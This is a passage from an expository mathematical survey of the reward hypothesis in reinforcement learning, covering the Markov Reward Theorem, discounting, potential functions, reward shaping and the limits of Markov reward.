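The reward of 2 doesn't affect the comparison, because both lotteries include t with the same probability. If t halved the value of the future, t·A would be worth only 7 and the lottery on the left 3.68, so the agent would prefer the lottery on the right.

When γ(t) = 1, both probabilities are ½. The agent faces an even chance of A or B and is indifferent to which of the two comes after t.

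### The Markov Reward Theorem

A Markov reward is one that we can compute from the latest transition alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the VNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each transition such that

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

defines a linear utility function for those preferences.

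The proof starts from the VNM utility function with u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) = u(t), and apply the axiom with A = h and B = ε. After multiplying by 1 + γ(t), the utilities of the two lotteries give

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0, this is the formula in the theorem.

For the converse, suppose the formula holds. By linearity it also holds for lotteries, so u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal and rearranging gives

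u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the axiom.

The proof is this short because the axiom already contains the discount factors. Memorylessness only requires that a past never reverse a preference, so one has to prove that a multiplier exists. Temporal γ-indifference is therefore harder to recognize as a principle of rational choice, although it is easy to test once someone proposes values for γ(t). The axiom also assumes that γ(t) is at most 1, while Pitis's axioms allow exceptions.

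An algorithm in the paper's appendix recovers the rewards and discount factors from preferences. It ranks the empty history, each transition alone and each transition performed twice, then finds their utilities by searching for break-even probabilities between the best and the worst of them. Because u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount factor is

γ(t) = [u(t·t) − u(t)] / u(t).

If performing a transition t once is worth 4 and performing it twice is worth 7.6, then its discount factor is γ(t) = 3.6/4 = 0.9. This formula fails when t has zero reward, so γ(t) must then be found by putting some other history after t. A number of comparisons roughly proportional to k log k, where k is the number of possible transitions, still determines preferences over infinitely many histories.

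### Episodes, discounts and averages

Let Vₙ(π) be the expected utility of the first n steps under policy π. As with multipliers, each reward is weighted by the product of the discount factors before it, so γ determines which of the usual objectives Vₙ equals.

A constant discount factor γ below 1 gives a discounted sum of rewards, and γ = 1 everywhere gives a plain total. A discount factor of zero ends an episode, such as a game or a delivery, because nothing after it counts. Many tasks said to have a constant discount factor actually use two values, zero at the end of the episode and a constant below 1 elsewhere.

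Bowling and colleagues suggest that tasks with many episodes have a discount factor of zero infinitely often. However, the first zero removes all rewards from later episodes from the sum. Suppose a courier gets a reward of 3 for driving to an address and 4 for handing over the parcel, which ends the episode. Ten deliveries have a utility of 7, the same as one. A policy's utility therefore depends only on its first episode, which is harmless if all the episodes are alike, but not if the courier could use one delivery to learn a shortcut for the next.

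The plain total also covers average reward, the long-run reward per step. Suppose one policy receives a reward of −50 at the start and then 2 on every step, while another receives 1 on every step. After n steps the totals are 2n − 50 and n, so the first policy is ahead from step 51 onward. In general, the difference between two totals, divided by n, approaches the difference between the averages, so a policy with a higher average eventually moves ahead and stays there.

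Policies with the same average reward can still differ in total reward. A policy that earns 1 on every step plus a single bonus of 10 stays 10 ahead of one that earns only 1 on every step. Someone who cares only about the long-run average would be indifferent between them. This may be why *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) classifies average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, even though David Abel is also an author of the 2023 paper.

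### Zero multipliers

Bowling and colleagues relate their axiom to the two axioms of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh in two equivalence theorems, both assuming the VNM axioms. In one, they show that additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every transition. This follows because, as we saw earlier, additivity is equivalent to u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h), and the Markov Reward Theorem gives the same formula when γ(t) = 1.

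The other theorem states that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) can be any number greater than or equal to zero. But setting γ(t) = 0 in the axiom gives

t·A ≈ t·B for all A and B.

If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures after t. Memorylessness forbids this if the agent prefers some of those futures to others when t does not precede them. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that γ(t) is positive. The equivalence is correct under that restriction, but this excludes the zero values of γ(t) that end episodes.

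Shakerinava and colleagues repair this by dividing memorylessness into two cases. For each transition t, one of the following must hold:

- For all A and B, t·A ≿ t·B if and only if A ≿ B.
- For all A and B, t·A ≈ t·B.

For transitions of the first kind, the earlier proof still gives a positive multiplier γ(t). For transitions of the second kind, which are terminal, u(t·h) is the same for every h, so it equals r(t) and the multiplier is zero. With this version of memorylessness, the equivalence holds for all γ(t) ≥ 0.

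We could also achieve this by keeping only half of the original axiom: if A ≿ B, then t·A ≿ t·B. Under the VNM axioms, this makes u(t·A) an affine function of u(A) with a nonnegative slope.

### Discounting and the chance of stopping

A common justification for discounting is that the future might not arrive. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the reward on step k a weight of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. Another agent adds up its rewards without discounting, but its process stops with probability 0.1 after every step, so it receives the reward on step k with probability 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. If their processes are otherwise the same, the two agents give every policy the same expected utility.

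The two agents can still disagree about individual histories. Suppose one history yields 10 on the first step, and another yields nothing on the first step and 10.5 on the second. The impatient agent prefers the first, because the second is worth only 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45 to it. The mortal agent prefers the second, because in that completed history it has survived and received 10.5. But when choosing between plans, the mortal agent would also take the 10 at once, because its 0.9 chance of surviving to the second step gives the other plan an expected value of 9.45. A researcher who asked both agents to compare clips of completed histories could therefore get opposite answers, even though the agents behave identically.

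The two agents behave differently if they can change the risk of stopping. A reward of 1 on every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to both. If a device reduced the chance of stopping to 0.01, the same rewards would be worth 100 to the mortal agent, so it should give up as much as 90 in reward to get the device. The impatient agent has no use for the device, because its discount factor is part of its preferences. Bowling and colleagues define goals before specifying any particular environment, so their framework treats γ as part of the goal and a chance of stopping as part of the environment.

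The two agents assign the same value to each policy only because they maximize an expected sum. If they maximized the expected square root of the sum, a single reward of 100 on the second step would be worth √90 ≈ 9.49 to the impatient agent and 0.9 × √100 = 9 to the mortal one.

### Koopmans's stationarity

Economists had axioms for discounting long before these theorems. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans studied preferences over endless streams of consumption without any lotteries. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) restates his postulates, of which two are especially important here:

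- Time separability: if two streams are the same from the third period onward, changing that common part does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Stationarity: putting the same consumption in front of two streams never changes which the agent prefers.

Together with continuity and other conditions, these are equivalent to a discounted sum,

u(x₀) + βu(x₁) + β²u(x₂) + …,

with a continuous function u and a discount factor β between 0 and 1.

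The constant discount factor comes from an argument much like the one for lotteries. Suppose utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each period. By stationarity, delaying every stream by one period does not change the ranking, so we can replace each period's function with the next period's and still represent the same preferences. Two such sums can represent the same ranking only if the functions in one are a common positive factor β times those in the other, plus constants. Each period's function is therefore β times the one before, apart from a constant. β must be below 1 because continuity requires the influence of distant periods to fade.

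Stationarity is memorylessness without lotteries, and it does not by itself imply a constant discount factor. The agent that found the park tiring and met friends at the bakery satisfies stationarity but violates time separability. If the trip ends at the square, the agent prefers the park route, by 3 to 1. If both routes continue in the same way to the museum, it prefers the bakery route, by 6 to 3.5.

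People may not satisfy stationarity. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone prefers 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, but after 100 days she prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow. A constant discount factor cannot explain this reversal, because the extra day reduces the relative value of the larger amount by the same proportion however far away the payments are. Hyperbolic discounting can explain it if, for example, an amount d days away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2d). The 110 dollars tomorrow are then worth 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7, less than 100 dollars now. If both payments are 100 days further away, the 110 dollars are worth 110/21.2 ≈ 5.19, more than the 100 dollars, which are worth 100/21 ≈ 4.76.

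Such a person may not be irrational merely because a delay affects her ranking. *Does Temporal Neutrality Imply Exponential Temporal Discounting?* (2022) concedes that stationarity has little intuitive appeal as a norm and tries to derive it from two premises inspired by temporal neutralism, the view that timing in itself should not matter. Her change of mind after 100 days is easier to criticize, because she might pay to secure the later payment and then pay again to get the earlier one. But if her preferences referred to calendar dates, she could violate stationarity without ever changing her mind.

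### Discounting and risk neutrality

Discounting money is more restrictive than discounting rewards. Suppose an agent's utility is f(x), where x is the present value of its payments and f is continuous and increasing, with f(0) = 0. If the agent's preferences are memoryless and payments can be of any size, f must be linear, which makes the agent risk-neutral about money.

The reason is that a payment now adds to the present value of what follows, while an uneventful step multiplies it by γ. The first effect allows only linear and exponential functions, as it did for total payoff. The second requires f(γx) to be a constant multiple of f(x), which rules out the exponential ones. This is why the exponential agent changed its mind about a gamble when an uneventful step delayed it.

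A related line of work in operations research concluded that the axioms behind discounting imply risk neutrality. It ranks random streams of payments directly and relies on conditions about adding and subtracting them. Such conditions can rule out risk aversion. For example, suppose X pays 10 dollars if a fair coin lands heads and costs 10 dollars if it lands tails, while Y does the reverse. The agent finds X and Y equally good. If adding the same random payment to both options never changes a comparison, X + X must be as good as Y + X. But X + X is a fair bet of 20 dollars, and Y + X always pays zero, so the agent must be indifferent between betting and not betting.

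Sobel (2024) shows that part of this conclusion holds under weaker assumptions. Four axioms, the most important of which is decomposition, imply that utility is a nondecreasing function of a linear function. Utility can be taken to be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Without that converse, preferences can be consistent with discounting but not with risk neutrality.

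The Markov Reward Theorem allows an agent to be risk-averse about money, because the reward can be any function of a payment. If the reward is the square root of the payment, for example, the agent can discount future rewards and still dislike risk. As with plain sums, the same function then determines how much the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time. *Once Upon a Time Preference* objects that aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption are different attitudes, and that the usual axioms of rational choice do not require one function to represent both. It argues that once we allow a general attitude to risk, rationality constraints eliminate pure time preference, which is discounting the future merely because it is later.

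*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues, by contrast, that learning algorithms should let us choose the discounting scheme and the attitude to risk separately. Separating them can describe a wider range of people, but some combinations produce reversals like the exponential agent's. No Markov reward with temporal γ-indifference can represent that agent's preferences.

### From finite histories to policies

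The theorem applies to finite histories, but a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare policies by the histories they produce in n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N, its lottery over n-step histories is at least as good as the other's. The preference may change many times before step N.

This rule can leave two policies unranked. Suppose γ = 1 everywhere. Policy A earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while policy B earns 0.5 on the first step and nothing after that.

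| Steps completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total under A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total under B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A is ahead after every odd number of steps and B after every even number, so there is no step after which one stays at least as good as the other. The ranking of policies is therefore incomplete, even though the ranking of finite lotteries is complete. If these are the only policies, there is no best one.

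Discounting usually removes the problem. With γ = 0.9, the total under A approaches 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 and stays above 0.5 from step 29 onward. But if B earned exactly 1/1.9 on the first step, A's total would keep moving above and below B's by ever smaller amounts, and the policies would again be unranked. The usual discounted objective compares the limits, so it would treat the policies as equal.

Under this rule, one policy can also be strictly better than another when the usual objective ranks them equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 0.1 on every step gives a total of 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A policy that earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards is therefore always ahead, although both have the same value in the limit.

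The theorem still holds for policies because both sides of the equivalence use the same rule. The utility of the n-step lottery under a policy is Vₙ, so preferences and rewards rank the policies the same way after every step and leave the same pairs unranked. A different rule, averaging the totals over time, would give 0.5 for both A and B, so they would tie. Pitis's horizon continuity would exclude A because its total does not converge. Abel and Ho call the 2023 rule natural, but "just one choice" among several.

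The rule also compares policies only after the same number of steps, so it never compares histories of different lengths, and preferences between policies therefore do not reveal everything that temporal γ-indifference constrains. Suppose an agent's utility is the plain sum of its rewards minus n², where n is the number of steps. Both policies lose the same n², so the plain sum represents the agent's ranking of policies perfectly. Yet the agent violates temporal γ-indifference, because the penalty for an extra step grows with the length of the history. The axiom is necessary for a Markov reward to represent preferences over all finite histories, but not for one to represent a ranking of policies.

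### What it means to settle the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues aim to specify what the reward hypothesis requires instead of declaring it true or false. Their answer depends on how one interprets Sutton's words.

If the reward may depend on the entire history, the VNM axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold. The reward for a transition t after a history h can be the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. For the agent that preferred the restaurant only after the park, going to the restaurant has a reward of 10 − 4 = 6 after the park and 3 − 2 = 1 after the bakery. But an agent would generally need a complete memory to compute such a reward, so the hypothesis becomes almost trivial. Requiring the reward to be Markov gives the hypothesis content, and the fifth axiom makes such a reward possible.

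"Cumulative sum" is also open to interpretation. Literally, it means adding up one number per step, which requires additivity. Bowling and colleagues also count sums in which each transition has its own discount factor, so their agent needs two numbers per step. The hypothesis is then compatible with more goals, including a preference for spreading luck across steps, which unequal discount factors can produce.

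The goal may also belong to someone other than the agent. Suppose the designer of a cleaning robot wants it to avoid breaking vases, but the robot's camera cannot see what falls behind it. The robot cannot compute a reward for intact vases from its own observations, so the designer, who can see the floor, has to send it. Bowling and colleagues call such goals objective. They call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward itself. The theorem applies to objective goals if the designer's preferences over the designer's own histories satisfy the five axioms.

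In this version the designer sends rewards that are already discounted, so the robot receives a single number at each step and adds these numbers up, as Sutton's wording suggests. The drawback is that the signal depends on the past. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that produces a signal of 4 on the first step would produce 3.6 on the second and about 0.02 on the 51st. The action would seem to become worthless to a robot that does not keep track of time. The designer could avoid this by sending the reward and the discount factor separately, which Bowling and colleagues mention as another plausible interpretation.

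One objection is that people often violate the VNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behavior is distinct from their goals, and that the theorem assumes only that one can express the goals rationally. This answers the objection, but it also means the theorem provides no evidence that human goals have this form.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things violate two of its axioms, independence and completeness. An animal may violate independence if it tries to gather food while keeping its risk of death below some limit, because such a constraint can reverse its preference between two options when the same alternative is mixed into both. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers,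 that no single scale can rank. They describe an organism's ultimate goal as surviving long enough to replicate, which is a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximize.

The argument against completeness is weaker. A threshold ranks all outcomes, since it puts those in which the organism survives above those in which it does not and treats the outcomes within each group as equally good. Completeness allows this indifference. A grasshopper may also be able to compare two of its own futures, even if nobody can say whether grass is better than a grasshopper. An agent would violate the axiom only if it had the goal but no view about which of two outcomes served it better. Evolution might be such an agent, but only if it has goals at all.

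Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it represents to the sentence's meaning. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing until we decide how to combine rewards over time and across chance outcomes, and two different reward functions can express the same goal. The Markov Reward Theorem describes what one language, Markov rewards, can express. Abel and Ho list other languages, including temporal logic, constraints and programs that produce rewards, and leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

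The reward hypothesis is therefore false for Markov rewards if it is meant to cover everything we might call a goal, since preferring the restaurant only after the park is a coherent goal that violates the fifth axiom. In practice, a designer can ask whether the preferences behind a particular task satisfy the axioms and, if they don't, whether a richer description of the state would make them do so.

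## Goal-seeking preferences depend only on where a sequence starts and ends

For some tasks, a designer can replace the rewards with a single number for each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast freestyle swimming with diving. In freestyle swimming, only the result counts, whatever stroke the swimmer uses. That result is a time, so the final state has to include the clock. Judges score a diver on the whole dive, so two dives that end in the same place can deserve very different scores. Chess and tennis are like freestyle swimming in this respect, while gymnastics and figure skating are like diving.

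### The axiom

Let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start in one state, and L′ and M′ lotteries over trajectories that start in another state or in the same one. Suppose that L′ leads to each final state with the same probability as L does, and M′ with the same probability as M. Path-obliviousness requires that, for all such lotteries, any lotteries N and K, and every probability p,

pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)K if and only if pL′ + (1−p)N ≿ pM′ + (1−p)K.

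As in the additivity axiom, N and K act as compensation, so the comparison comes out the same in every case only if

u(L) − u(M) = u(L′) − u(M′).

How much better one set of final states is than another cannot depend on where the agent started or how it got there.

Additivity is a special case of path-obliviousness. It lets us replace a past τ₁ with another past τ₂ before two lotteries A and B. The final states depend only on A and B, so setting L = τ₁·A, M = τ₁·B, L′ = τ₂·A and M′ = τ₂·B in path-obliviousness gives the additivity axiom.

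The new axiom also implies that any two trajectories with the same first and last states are equally good. Call them τ₁ and τ₂, and let L = M′ = τ₁, M = L′ = τ₂, N = K and p = ½. Independence lets us cancel N, which leaves τ₁ ≿ τ₂ if and only if τ₂ ≿ τ₁. By completeness at least one of these holds, so both do.

### The potential function

Suppose there is a root state s0 from which the agent can reach every other state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences then satisfy the VNM axioms and path-obliviousness if and only if there is a number φ(s) for each state s such that

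u(ε) = 0 and u(τ) = φ(last state of τ) − φ(first state of τ)

defines a linear utility function for them. They call φ the potential function.

For the proof, additivity already gives us a reward for each transition, with utility as the sum. Set φ(s0) = 0. For every other state s, pick a trajectory from s0 to s and let φ(s) be its utility. It makes no difference which one we pick, because all trajectories from s0 to s are equally good. Now take any trajectory τ from s to s′, and let τ₀ lead from s0 to s. Then τ₀·τ leads from s0 to s′, so

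φ(s′) = u(τ₀·τ) = u(τ₀) + u(τ) = φ(s) + u(τ),

and therefore u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

Conversely, if utility has this form, replacing L with L′ and M with M′ preserves the order, because both utilities change by the same amount. That amount depends only on the potentials of the two starting states.

Choosing a different φ(s0) adds the same constant to every potential, and we can still rescale all utilities. The potential function is therefore unique up to positive affine transformation.

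The theorem can fail without the root state, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe as a simplifying assumption. Suppose one-way buses are the only transport between three villages and three beaches. Buses run from village A to beaches X and Z, from B to X and Y, and from C to Y and Z. The bus from A to X has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. Any two villages have only one beach in common, so the same choice between beaches never arises in two villages, and these preferences satisfy the axiom. But no potential function fits these rewards, because the five rewards of zero would give all six places the same potential, and the bus from A to X would then also have a reward of zero.

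### A test on the rewards

If an agent's preferences are additive and the process has a root, the preferences are path-oblivious exactly when all routes between the same two states have the same total reward. A loop starts and ends at the same state, as does the empty trajectory there. The empty trajectory has zero total reward, so the rewards around every loop must also sum to zero.

In the running example, the agent can never return to a place it has left, so there are no ordinary loops and any rewards would pass this test. But with the earlier rewards of 3 for the park route and 1 for the bakery route, the agent is not indifferent between the two. To detect this, the test must also include loops that run some transitions backward, counting the rewards of those transitions with the opposite sign. Going out through the park and back past the bakery gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent fails the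 test.

A proof in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses such signed sums to construct a potential function, without needing a root, whenever the states are connected and all loops of this kind sum to zero. The bus example fails the loop condition, since the loop from A to X, back to B, on to Y, back to C, on to Z and back to A sums to 1.

One can assign potentials along one route to each state and then check that the remaining transitions agree with them, instead of checking every loop. The running example has six states and six transitions, so five rewards determine the potentials, which then determine the sixth reward. Ten copies of its first stage have 31 states and 40 transitions, so 30 rewards can be chosen freely instead of 40. If there is only one route from the root to each state, path-obliviousness adds no constraint beyond additivity.

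Now suppose that home has a potential of 0, the square 2, the museum 3 and the restaurant 6.

| Trajectory | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the square, by either route | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| Square to the restaurant | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Square to the museum | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Home to the restaurant, by either route | 6 − 0 | 6 |
| Home to the museum, by either route | 3 − 0 | 3 |

The agent may still like being in the park. If the park has a potential of 5, a trip that ends there has a utility of 5. But going on to the square lowers its utility by 3, so the agent is no better off there than if it had gone past the bakery. The route matters only if the trip might end before the square.

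### Reaching a goal

Suppose an agent cares only about ending in one of several goal states. We can give each goal state a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. If the agent starts outside the goal states, a trajectory has utility 1 if it ends in a goal state and 0 otherwise, so the agent's expected utility is the probability of ending in a goal state. If the agent starts in a goal state, its expected utility is that probability minus 1. In both cases, the agent maximizes its expected utility by maximizing this probability.

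The corresponding rewards are 1 for entering the set of goal states, −1 for leaving it and 0 for any other transition. Without the −1, an agent that entered and left the set ten times would receive a total reward of 10, while one that entered once and stayed would receive 1.

Ending in a goal state is also different from having visited one. Suppose someone wants to see the sea at least once and does not mind going home afterward. If the potential is 1 at the sea and 0 at home, going home cancels the value of the visit. Potentials can represent this preference only if the state records whether she has been to the sea.

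Potentials can take intermediate values too. A chess player might give a win a potential of 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, which makes a certain draw as good as an even chance of winning or losing. If she needs a win to stay in the tournament, she might give the draw only 0.1 and accept much worse odds of winning to avoid it.

### What the convention on empty trajectories excludes

An agent that ranks trajectories by φ(last state) alone satisfies the VNM axioms, because it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function. It also satisfies path-obliviousness, because replacing a lottery with another that has the same final states does not change this expected value. But its utility function is not a difference in potential. With the potentials above, going from home to the square would be worth 2 and going from the square to the restaurant 6, while the whole trip would be worth 6 instead of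 their sum, 8.

This agent prefers the empty trajectory at the restaurant to the empty trajectory at home. The convention u(ε) = 0 rules out that preference, so the agent is not a counterexample to the theorem.

Without the convention, the two axioms lead to a more general formula. All trajectories between the same two states still have the same utility. Take one trajectory from s to x and another from s to y. By path-obliviousness, the difference in their utility is the same as for trajectories that lead to x and y from the root. If φ(x) is now the utility of going from the root to x, it follows that

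u(τ) = φ(last state) + c(first state),

where c can be any function of the states. The convention requires this to be zero when a trajectory begins and ends in the same state without a step, so c = −φ. Ranking by the last state means c = 0.

The choice of c does not affect the comparison between two options that start in the same state, or that have the same probability of starting in each state, because it adds the same amount to both. It therefore never affects what an agent should do from its current state. It matters only when the options start differently. For example, walking from home to the square is better than going from the square to the museum, by 2 to 1, when judged by the difference in potential, but the trip to the museum is better, by 3 to 2, when judged by the potential of the last state alone.

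This question arises whenever researchers ask people to compare clips that begin in different states. In the delivery game, people's correction for the van's starting position fell about halfway between the two rules.

### Delay and processes that never end

Suppose we add a way back from the square to the agent's home. The rewards around this loop must sum to zero, so walking back has a reward of −2. The agent can then go back and forth a hundred times before it goes to the restaurant, and the trip still has a utility of 6, so a path-oblivious agent is indifferent to how late it reaches its goal.

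A penalty of c per step usually violates the axiom, because a loop of n steps then sums to −cn instead of 0. The original running example, which has no way home, is an exception. Both routes to the square take two steps, so a penalty of 0.5 per step lowers their totals equally, and potentials of 0, 1, 1.5 and 4.5 for home, the square, the museum and the restaurant reproduce the new utilities. But if there were also a direct path from home to the square with the same benefit of 2, it would be worth 1.5 and the longer routes only 1, which would violate the axiom. An agent that cares about delay is then path-oblivious only if the state includes the elapsed time.

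If the agent can continue forever, its utility may also be undefined. The utility of an infinite trajectory is the limit of φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) as T grows, where s_T is the state after T steps. If the agent starts at the square and alternates between the restaurant and the square, this difference alternates between 4 and 0, so it has no limit. In a process with finitely many states, the limit exists only if the agent eventually stays among states with the same potential.

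The limit can fail to exist even when the expected utility after each step is constant. Suppose the agent starts at the square, and at every step a fair coin toss determines whether it will be at the square or the restaurant next. Its expected utility after each step is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. But it will almost certainly keep changing places forever, so the utility of its trajectory has no limit. Under Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's definition, the policy has no value, because they take the limit for each trajectory before averaging. Bowling and colleagues compare policies after the same finite number of steps, so they could still rank this one.

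If the potentials are bounded, average reward cannot distinguish between policies in such processes. The total reward never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest potential, so the average per step approaches zero under every policy.

### Reward shaping

Differences in potential also appear in reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to a task to help a program learn it faster. The added rewards can change which behavior is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

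The loop test shows the problem. Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. Moving forward and back again then gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the loop's total is 2 − 4 = −2, the same as it was before either change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. For any potential function Φ, adding

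γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policies are optimal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, presents loops that sum to zero as the intuition behind this result when there is no discounting.

Over T steps, the discounted additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because the potentials in between cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every policy that starts in s_0.

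The potential affects how the program learns without changing which actions are best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a program that has no shaping rewards but uses the potential to set its initial estimates of each action's value. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at those values. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) is the best value available from s in the original task, then the best value in the shaped task is zero in every state. The program can then recognize an optimal action from its immediate expected reward.

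A path-oblivious agent's only objective is the difference in potential between the first and last states. Nothing is discounted, and the potential of a finite trajectory's last state remains in the total. If we used the same potentials as shaping rewards in a discounted process that never ends, with no other rewards, every policy would have the value −φ(s_0), so the agent would have no reason to go to the restaurant.

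The last state's potential can also remain by accident when researchers train a program in episodes of limited length. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that this potential depends on the policy, so the program no longer optimizes the original objective. Suppose an episode starts at the square and ends after one step, with a reward of 5 for the museum and 4 for the restaurant. Without discounting, shaping with the potentials above changes these rewards to 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 for the museum and 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 for the restaurant, which reverses their order.

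Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The totals are then 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 − 2 = 2, so the museum is better again. The same correction would leave a path-oblivious agent indifferent between all episodes with the same start, because it ranks them only by the potential where they end.

Setting the final potentials to zero also has a drawback in reward shaping. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal brings a reward, all episodes that fail to reach it then have the same total, however close they came. Its method keeps the final potentials to speed up learning, but no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

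Discounting also changes the loop test, because the shaping rewards around a loop no longer have to sum to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a cycle produces no shaping reward. If γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = −10, a two-step loop from s back to s has a discounted sum of 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. The agent still gains nothing by looping, because the discounted shaping rewards from s total 10 whatever it does. If it goes around the loop first, it gets 1.9 from the loop and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from everything after it.

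With discounting, even a fixed penalty per step can be a form of shaping. If the discount factor is 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to every reward. In a process that never ends, this changes no decision, because the agent receives the penalty at every step under every policy, including the steps after it reaches its goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that additions which do not come from a potential function can make the wrong policy optimal in some process. A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the original rewards therefore has to use a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this result by showing that it still holds if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. The paper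 compares shaping rewards to a conservative force, such as gravity, for which the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path.

More changes to the rewards are harmless if the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes one that moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose a detour sign leads to the park or the bakery with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for arriving at the park and subtracting 1 at the bakery leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. But if the two routes to the square had the same total reward before, they now differ by 2, and the agent is no longer path-oblivious. So we can't tell from the agent's choice of policies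 in this process whether it cares only about where it ends up.

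## Preferences that depend on the past

Many agents care how they reached their current state, so they are not path-oblivious. Suppose a woman eats lunch and dinner in a canteen that offers fish or pasta at each meal, and she wants each dish once a day, in either order. At dinner she prefers whichever dish she did not have at lunch. If the state records only which meal it is, her preference at dinner depends on something outside the state, which violates memorylessness.

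### Two tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a process with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. They prove that no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type of counterexample, because how desirable an action is in one state depends on what the agent does in the other.

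Abel and colleagues assume a fixed discount factor, but allowing a separate multiplier for each transition would not capture her preferences either. Let d(fish) and d(pasta) be the utilities of the two dinners on their own. If both multipliers are positive, preferring pasta after a fish lunch requires d(pasta) > d(fish), while preferring fish after a pasta lunch requires d(fish) > d(pasta). These cannot both be true. A multiplier of zero would make her indifferent between the two dinners, which she is not.

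Bowling and colleagues conclude that the example violates temporal γ-indifference, but they consider only one of the two possible first actions in their explanation. After fish at lunch, pasta must be the better dinner, which is consistent with the axiom. The contradiction appears only when we also consider pasta at lunch.

Abel and colleagues give another example, which Bowling and colleagues call the steady-state type. Suppose a designer accepts only one policy for a robot, under which it stays in the kitchen but would mop the floor if it were ever in the hall. A policy that stays in the kitchen but would not mop in the hall produces the same behavior, so every reward function, even one that depends on the past, gives both policies the same value. The designer's preference violates Pitis's axiom that unrealizable actions are irrelevant. It also violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption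 that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce.

### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that some combination of a process and a task has no suitable Markov reward. Abel and Ho restate the result for acceptable policies as holding in any finite process. This is too strong, because in a process with one state and two actions, a suitable Markov reward exists for every set of acceptable policies.

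The answer also depends on what a suitable reward has to do. Suppose the woman only wants to avoid having pasta twice. If each fish dish has a reward of 1, each pasta dish has a reward of 0, and there is no discounting, the four possible days have total rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable day is better than the unacceptable one. But Abel and colleagues usually require all acceptable policies to be equally good. Fish at lunch followed by either dish must then have the same value, so fish and pasta at dinner must have the same reward, and having pasta twice becomes as good as the other three days.

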